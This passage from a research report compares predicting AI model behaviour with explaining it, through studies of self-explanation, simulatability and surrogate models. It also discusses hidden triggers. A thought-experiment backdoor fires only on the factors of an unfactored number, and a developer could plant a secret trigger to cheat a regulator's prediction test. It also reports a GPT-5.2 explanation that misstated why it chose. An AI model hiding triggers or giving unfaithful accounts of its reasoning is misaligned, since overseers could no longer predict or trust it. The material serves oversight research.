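Fine-tuning a model to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour, which would make the training labels out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the labels go out of date in this way. Suppose Qwen3-8B answers A when a question includes a hint and B when it doesn't. The training label is that removing the hint changes the answer to B. After training, the model may answer B with or without the hint, so the label no longer describes its behaviour.

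The researchers trained Qwen on such labels while penalising changes in its answers. The penalty reduced the drift but didn't stop it. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements that might flatter the user, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

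Guo and colleagues think the explanations follow the model's current behaviour only if the labels agree with that behaviour often enough during training. To test this, they relabelled the hint questions at every step and made a chosen share of the labels wrong. The explanations followed the current behaviour when at least about 70% of the labels were right, but at 60% they described both the old and the new behaviour poorly. An experiment with different learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights, gave evidence against this account, so other conditions probably matter too.

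The explanations could also cover behaviour that the model learned separately. While training Qwen to explain its answers to ordinary questions, the researchers also taught it answers to nonsense questions about invented things, without explanations. For 90.5% of those nonsense questions and 79.8% of new ones, it correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answer. A version of Qwen that had never trained on the nonsense questions predicted this model's answers to them no better than chance.

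This is encouraging for developers who want a model to report unintended effects of later training, but all of these explanations cover only the effect of removing or changing a cue in the prompt. Researchers still disagree about whether an outside model with enough data could make the same predictions.

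## How predicting a model differs from explaining it

A metamodel can predict a model's outputs without following the steps that produce them. Those steps are the model's mechanism, and people who ask for an explanation usually want to know them. Often a prediction is enough, as when a designer comparing car bodies needs only the crash network's outputs. The difference matters when someone changes the model or gives it inputs unlike those in the tests.

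### Three programs that add

Consider three short programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

- **Program A** adds them one at a time.
- **Program B** multiplies *n* by *n* + 1 and halves the result.
- **Program C** works like A, but returns 0 if *n* is 28,417.

Programs A and B run on a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, so the largest number it can hold is 2,147,483,647. For *n* = 100, both return 5,050, and they agree on every *n* up to 46,340. At 46,341, the product in B is too large to store and wraps round to a negative number, so B returns −1,073,716,337. Program A gives the right answer up to *n* = 65,535.

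For *n* up to 46,340, A and B are perfect metamodels of each other, and no test in that range can show which steps either one uses. Someone who had read the code could have predicted, without running it, that B would fail at 46,341 and that it would not fail there on a 64-bit computer.

Program C is harder to tell from A by testing. If a tester tries 1,000 random values of *n* up to 46,340, there is a 98% chance that C matches A every time.

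Many tests of explanations assume that two models make the same predictions "if and only if they use the same reasoning process" (quoted in *From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption in 2020. Programs A and B are a counterexample, because they make the same predictions using different processes. Language models are a counterexample in the other direction, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs.

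### What a million matching tests show

A tester could find the flaw in C by trying every value of *n*, but nobody can try every prompt on a language model. Suppose that a metamodel has matched a language model on a million random prompts. If the two differ on a share *p* of all prompts, the chance of seeing no mismatch in the test is (1 − *p*) to the power of a million. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

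$$(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.000003$$

The test therefore can't rule out a mismatch rate of three in a million, or about 3,000 in a billion uses. The true number may be zero, but to lower the bound to one mismatch in a billion uses, the tester would need three billion tests without a mismatch.

The calculation also assumes that the uses come from the same distribution as the tests. That assumption fails if somebody knows the trigger and sends it on purpose. If the trigger is a code word of ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possible words. Even if each of the million test prompts contained a random one, the chance that any of them included the trigger would be about one in 141 million.

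Testers can't produce some triggers. AI safety researchers have imagined a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of a particular huge number that nobody has factored. The model could recognise the factors with a single multiplication, but no tester could find them. The rare-behaviour forecasts described earlier wouldn't help much, because they extrapolate from queries that come close to causing the behaviour, and this model would respond to nearly correct factors as it would to any other input.

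### Cannonballs, flagpoles and barometers

The philosophers of science Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) tied explanation closely to prediction in *The Logic of Explanation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they required an explanation to be a logical argument from true premises, including a law of nature, to a description of what is being explained. For example, the path of a cannonball follows from Newton's laws and the details of how it was fired. Someone could use this argument to predict the path before the shot or to explain it afterwards.

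Philosophers call the parallel between explanation and prediction the symmetry thesis. Suchting (1967) splits it into the claim that adequate explanations could have served as predictions and the claim that adequate predictive arguments could serve as explanations.

The second claim fails for a flagpole. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and the shadow is 10 metres long, the pole must be 10 metres high. This argument has true premises and uses the law that light travels in straight lines, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length, not the other way round. You can check this by changing each in turn. Sawing off the top of the pole shortens the shadow, but washing out the shadow with a floodlight does nothing to the pole. Douglas (2009), in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, gives the example of a falling barometer, which predicts rain but is a "lousy explanation"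 of it. Rudin makes much the same point in objecting that readable metamodels may predict the right output from the wrong features.

Critics also attacked the first claim. One argued that evolutionary biology explains the past without predicting the future. By the late 1960s, most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis.

Douglas agrees that they had good reasons, but thinks they then separated the two ideas too completely. She sees an explanation as a tool for generating new predictions, and is suspicious of a scientific explanation that generates none. She points out that Hempel and Oppenheim originally said explanation was important because of its "potential predictive force", in a paragraph that Hempel dropped when he reprinted the paper in 1965. Her view is useful in practice because testing an explanation's predictions can show that it merely sounds right.

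The same distinction applies when statisticians choose a model. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, warns that researchers in many disciplines assume a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) summarises her distinction between explanatory modelling, which starts from a theory and tests it on data, and predictive modelling, which can use any method that predicts new observations.

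The noisy chemical experiment from the section on polynomials shows how prediction and explanation can conflict. Its estimated coefficient for temperature was −1.3, with a standard error of 3.6. Suppose the true coefficient is −1.3. At the high or low temperature setting, leaving temperature out of the formula adds 1.3², or about 1.7, to the expected squared error of a prediction. Including the noisy estimate adds 3.6², or about 13. So the formula without temperature predicts better, even though temperature affects the yield and belongs in any explanation of it.

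### Same answers, different reasons

Outsiders can't inspect the internals of most commercial language models, so many researchers study open models and hope that their findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using eleven models from four families (Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini). These models are metamodels only in the loose sense that one stands in for another, since nobody had trained them to imitate one another.

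In the main experiment, the models answered yes/no questions about short passages. For each answer, the researchers calculated the log-odds:

$$\ell = \ln P(\text{yes}) - \ln P(\text{no})$$

They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much ℓ changed. Suppose a passage contains two sentences that each support "yes". Two models may both give log-odds of 3 but depend differently on the two sentences. Deleting the first might lower one model's log-odds by 2.5 and barely affect the other's.

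The table shows the median r² (squared correlation) over pairs of models, first for the log-odds themselves and then for the effects of the deletions:

| Questions | Answers | Effects of deletions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "yes" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "no" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "yes", both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer is "no", both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

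Over all questions, the models agreed much more on the answers than on which sentences mattered. But two models can get a high r² on answers just by separating the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap nearly disappears, and it reverses where both models are right. Keeping only the right answers narrows the range of log-odds, which usually lowers a correlation, so the reversal isn't good evidence that models that are both right share their reasons.

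When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, the r² for the effects of the deletions fell to 0.17, while the r² for answers stayed at 0.72. So a stand-in that predicts another model's answers well may be poor at identifying which words that model depends on.

Similar attention patterns are weak evidence that two models work in the same way. The open models' attention patterns were very similar, with a median r² of 0.90, but one model's attention to a sentence explained only about 0.2% of the variation in the effect of deleting that sentence on another model's answer.

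Qwen 2.5 14B, used as a stand-in for GPT-4o, was better at identifying the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o when one sentence clearly settled the question. On the third of prompts with the strongest support from a single sentence, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words. On the other prompts, it was right 47% of the time.

### Using prediction to test explanations

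A language model can also explain itself in words, but nobody can look up the true reasons for its answer and compare. Researchers therefore often measure simulatability, which is how well someone given an explanation of a model can predict its outputs. A typical test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and have it explain its answer.
2. Show a predictor, who may be a person or another language model, the question, the answer and a related question. Ask for a prediction of the model's answer to the related question.
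3. Ask for the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. Run the model on the related question and compare the accuracy of the two predictions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

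If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of questions on topics such as heart disease, employees who might quit, and moral dilemmas. The related question in each pair came from real data and differed from the original in at most about two features, such as a patient's age. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with normalized gains from 11% to 37%.

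Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

A helpful explanation doesn't have to come from self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer, the gain dropped by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from about 36% to 32% for the GPT-5 family. The drop appeared in all five families, so models probably have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

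Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found something similar for questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly right predictions by 24 percentage points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18 points for other models' answers. About three quarters of its value therefore came from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent reader's answers. Short justifications written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points.

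### What happened when people made the predictions

An earlier paper, Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), also tested people. Its 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to variations of questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

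When language models made the predictions instead of people, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the language model made the same yes/no prediction as the people only about 60% of the time. A high score with an automated predictor therefore doesn't show that an explanation helps people.

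The participants' notes suggest why greater confidence came with so little accuracy. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. But some dropped a correct guess because of a persuasive detail. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

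### Training explanations to be predictive

If good explanations help people predict what a model will do, developers could reward the model for giving explanations that help people predict its behaviour. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried this on a model's step-by-step reasoning. They added a cue to some prompts, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. They rewarded reasoning that mentioned the cue's influence when removing the cue changed the answer, and reasoning that mentioned no influence when removing it didn't.

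For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, this training added about 35 points to the score of a monitor that read the reasoning to detect which cues had mattered. The improvement was only about 2 points on more varied related questions, and the training did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one. A planted cue is an easy case because the researchers already know which part of the prompt to ask about.

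In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for behaviour whose cause nobody knew in advance. They ran models on prompts from real users and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out surprising answers, edit the prompts and rerun them. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script that used a function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 answers. The parameter names sound like limits and had misled the model. When the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

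The experiments provided test questions about whether a certain edit would greatly change how often a behaviour occurs. Two Qwen models explained their own behaviour, but their explanations didn't help any of five predictors answer these questions. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to produce explanations like the ones from the experiments. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the trained models described specific causes confidently and were often wrong. The stronger predictors already did well from the transcript alone, so wrong explanations could lower their accuracy more.

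Three tools that read activations, including the activation oracles from the previous section, gave no improvement either. All three had worked on models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually visible in the prompt. The tools often described both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

These results don't contradict Mayne and colleagues. When a model predicts heart disease from a short list of features, its explanation can give a rule that the predictor can apply to the next patient. The rule behind a strange mistake in a long conversation is much harder to put into words. Karvonen and colleagues also mention this difference in tasks as a possible reason for the different results.

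### Predictors that ignore the explanation

A simulatability test can also fail because the predictor doesn't need the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) had language models predict what a smaller text classifier would do. Half of the test cases were the classifier's errors, so a predictor that always gave the true class would agree with the classifier 50% of the time. On several datasets, predictors that received only a description of the task and the names of the classes agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time, so they must have predicted at least 40% of its errors.

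Adding explanations changed few predictions, and their quality seemed to matter little. For a classifier that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another listed "Professor" and "Scholarship" as evidence against the class. Both methods led to the same average score.

A common remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the predictor can't do the task itself. Poché and colleagues found that this rewards any explanation that gives away the hidden name. An "explanation" that was just the word "surgeon" whenever the classifier chose that class beat every real method, although it gave no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including it as a baseline in every such test and using more cases in which the classifier is wrong.

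Mayne and colleagues subtract the predictor's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it, so the explanation gets no credit for what the predictor could already do. But an explanation can still score well by helping the predictor with the task, as Llama's reasoning did when it helped to predict other models.

### New inputs, changed models and rare triggers

The three adding programs show what a correct account of a mechanism offers beyond a metamodel fitted to outputs:

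| Situation | Metamodel fitted to outputs | Account of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Reliable only for inputs like the fitted ones | Can predict failures elsewhere, such as B's at 46,341 |
| Changed model | Needs new runs to check or refit it | Can predict the effect, such as B's recovery on a 64-bit computer |
| Rare trigger | Misses it unless a run happened to include it | Reveals it if the account covers that part, as in C |

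The right-hand column shows a best case. Anyone can read a three-line program, but nobody has a complete account of a large language model's mechanism, and a partial one may leave out the part that contains the trigger. The author of C could also hide the trigger from readers. The code could scramble *n* with a function that nobody knows how to reverse, then compare the result with a stored value instead of comparing *n* with 28,417. A reader would see that a trigger exists, but could find it only by trying inputs. If the inputs were ten-letter code words instead of numbers, that could take trillions of attempts.

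An account of a mechanism is also a kind of model, so it needs fidelity tests too. For example, "Program B computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2" is a natural summary of B's code, but it is false for *n* above 46,340. Researchers can test an account by using it to predict what the mechanism will do, especially after they change part of it, and then checking the prediction. Suppressing Llama's date-related neurons, as described in the previous section, was a test of this kind. Such tests cover only the inputs and changes that someone has tried.

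### Metamodels trained on interventions

Experiments can give a metamodel some of the advantages of an explanation. A metamodel fitted only to observations of flagpoles and their shadows can learn that taller poles have longer shadows, but not which causes which. If the data also includes cases where someone sawed a pole shorter or washed out a shadow with a floodlight, the metamodel can learn that the pole's height affects the shadow and not the reverse.

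Datamodels and some behaviour forecasters already learn from interventions like these, and Transluce's planned oversight model would too.

Besides teaching two Qwen models to explain their behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues trained them on around 40,000 yes/no questions about whether a certain edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. This training clearly worked. On new cases, the trained models had almost the same AUC as Claude Opus 4.8, which is much stronger than the smaller Qwen model. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about the smaller Qwen model, it predicted that model's behaviour as well as the Qwen model did. In this test at least, the data about prompt edits seems to have mattered more than any access the model had to itself.

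A metamodel like this still needs someone to propose the edit, and a programmer who never suspects the parameter names won't ask what happens if they change. A good explanation could point out a cause the programmer hadn't considered. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues regard explanations as the more useful target, even though training for them worked less well.

### Should developers have to predict their models?

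Some people have proposed making prediction a condition for releasing an AI model. Under a strict version from 2023, a regulator would give a language model's developers several hundred varied prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally". Without running the model, the developers would have to state the probabilities of its most likely next words, for example 4% for "unlocked" and 1.5% for "achieved". They could use other AI systems only if they could predict those systems equally well. They could not release the model if their average error exceeded a set limit.

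Passing the test would be impressive evidence that the developers know what they are doing, but it may be impossible in practice. According to the proposal, even a two-layer network with 6.3 million parameters was probably out of reach without a serious research effort. The proposal's supporters could accept the long halt in AI development that would result, but a test that nobody can pass doesn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

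Critics also doubted that passing would show the right kind of understanding. Someone might predict a language model well by becoming very good at predicting ordinary text, or by training a similar model and watching what it does. The rule about helpers forbids an unpredictable copy, but not skill at predicting text. A developer could also cheat by training the model to follow simple word-pair statistics just closely enough to pass, or by adding a secret trigger that the regulator's prompts would almost certainly not contain. Car makers have cheated in a similar way, using software that reduced emissions only during official tests.

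The main reply was that developers would have to model what happens inside the network to make precise enough predictions over enough varied prompts. This may be true of networks that nobody designed to deceive, but it isn't true in general, since Programs A and B predict each other perfectly for any *n* up to 46,340. A stronger version of the test would also require developers to predict what happens when someone alters the network's activations, which general knowledge of text wouldn't reveal. The proposal first presented the test as sufficient for release, but after these objections its author recommended it only as one test among several.

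In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Chan suggests a milder version. Developers would run some evaluations, meaning tests for things like dangerous abilities, and then predict the results of others they haven't run. If their predictions are little better than guesses, a regulator could ask for more testing or closer monitoring before release.

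This requires much less than word-by-word probabilities, and developers could try it internally straight away. Chan is unsure whether it would be worth the trouble. A developer who doubts the first evaluations could run more of them instead. If nobody can predict the results well, a bad score is also weak evidence about a particular developer. Assessors' weak results within a single benchmark suggest that this could happen for individual questions, though overall success rates seem easier to predict. Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, but if the regulator penalizes only underestimates, developers can protect themselves by always predicting high.

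### Systems that can only be run

All such rules assume that somebody can predict a model without running it, which may be impossible for some systems. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be long before it gets there, but some ecologists think we can find out exactly how an ecosystem will develop only by letting it develop. They call such systems computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can skip the steps in between and still reach the right result.

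A process can be irreducible even when we can explain it completely. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules are easy to learn, yet mathematicians have proved that no method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. So a person can know a mechanism completely and still be unable to predict what it will do, which is another counterexample to the first half of the symmetry thesis.

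Some critics of interpretability research argue that advanced AI systems will be irreducible as well, because their behaviour will depend on long exchanges with people and other systems, much as a species' fate depends on its environment. On this view, developers couldn't predict what a system will do after release even from a detailed account of its circuits, and running it in a laboratory wouldn't reproduce the world it will act in. These critics prefer simple safeguards with more predictable effects, such as limiting what the system can do.

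The argument is an analogy with ecosystems, and nobody has shown that it holds for language models. Some evidence in this report counts against the argument's strongest form. Probes often predicted a language model's final answer before the model had written any reasoning, so the reasoning wasn't always a necessary step. But those were short classification tasks, and an agent that works for days among other agents may well be harder to predict.

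Even an irreducible system can have predictable averages. A gas contains too many molecules to track one by one, but its pressure follows a simple law. In the single-server queue, the simulator has to work through 499 customers to compute exactly how long the 500th will wait, but a short formula gives the long-run average wait.
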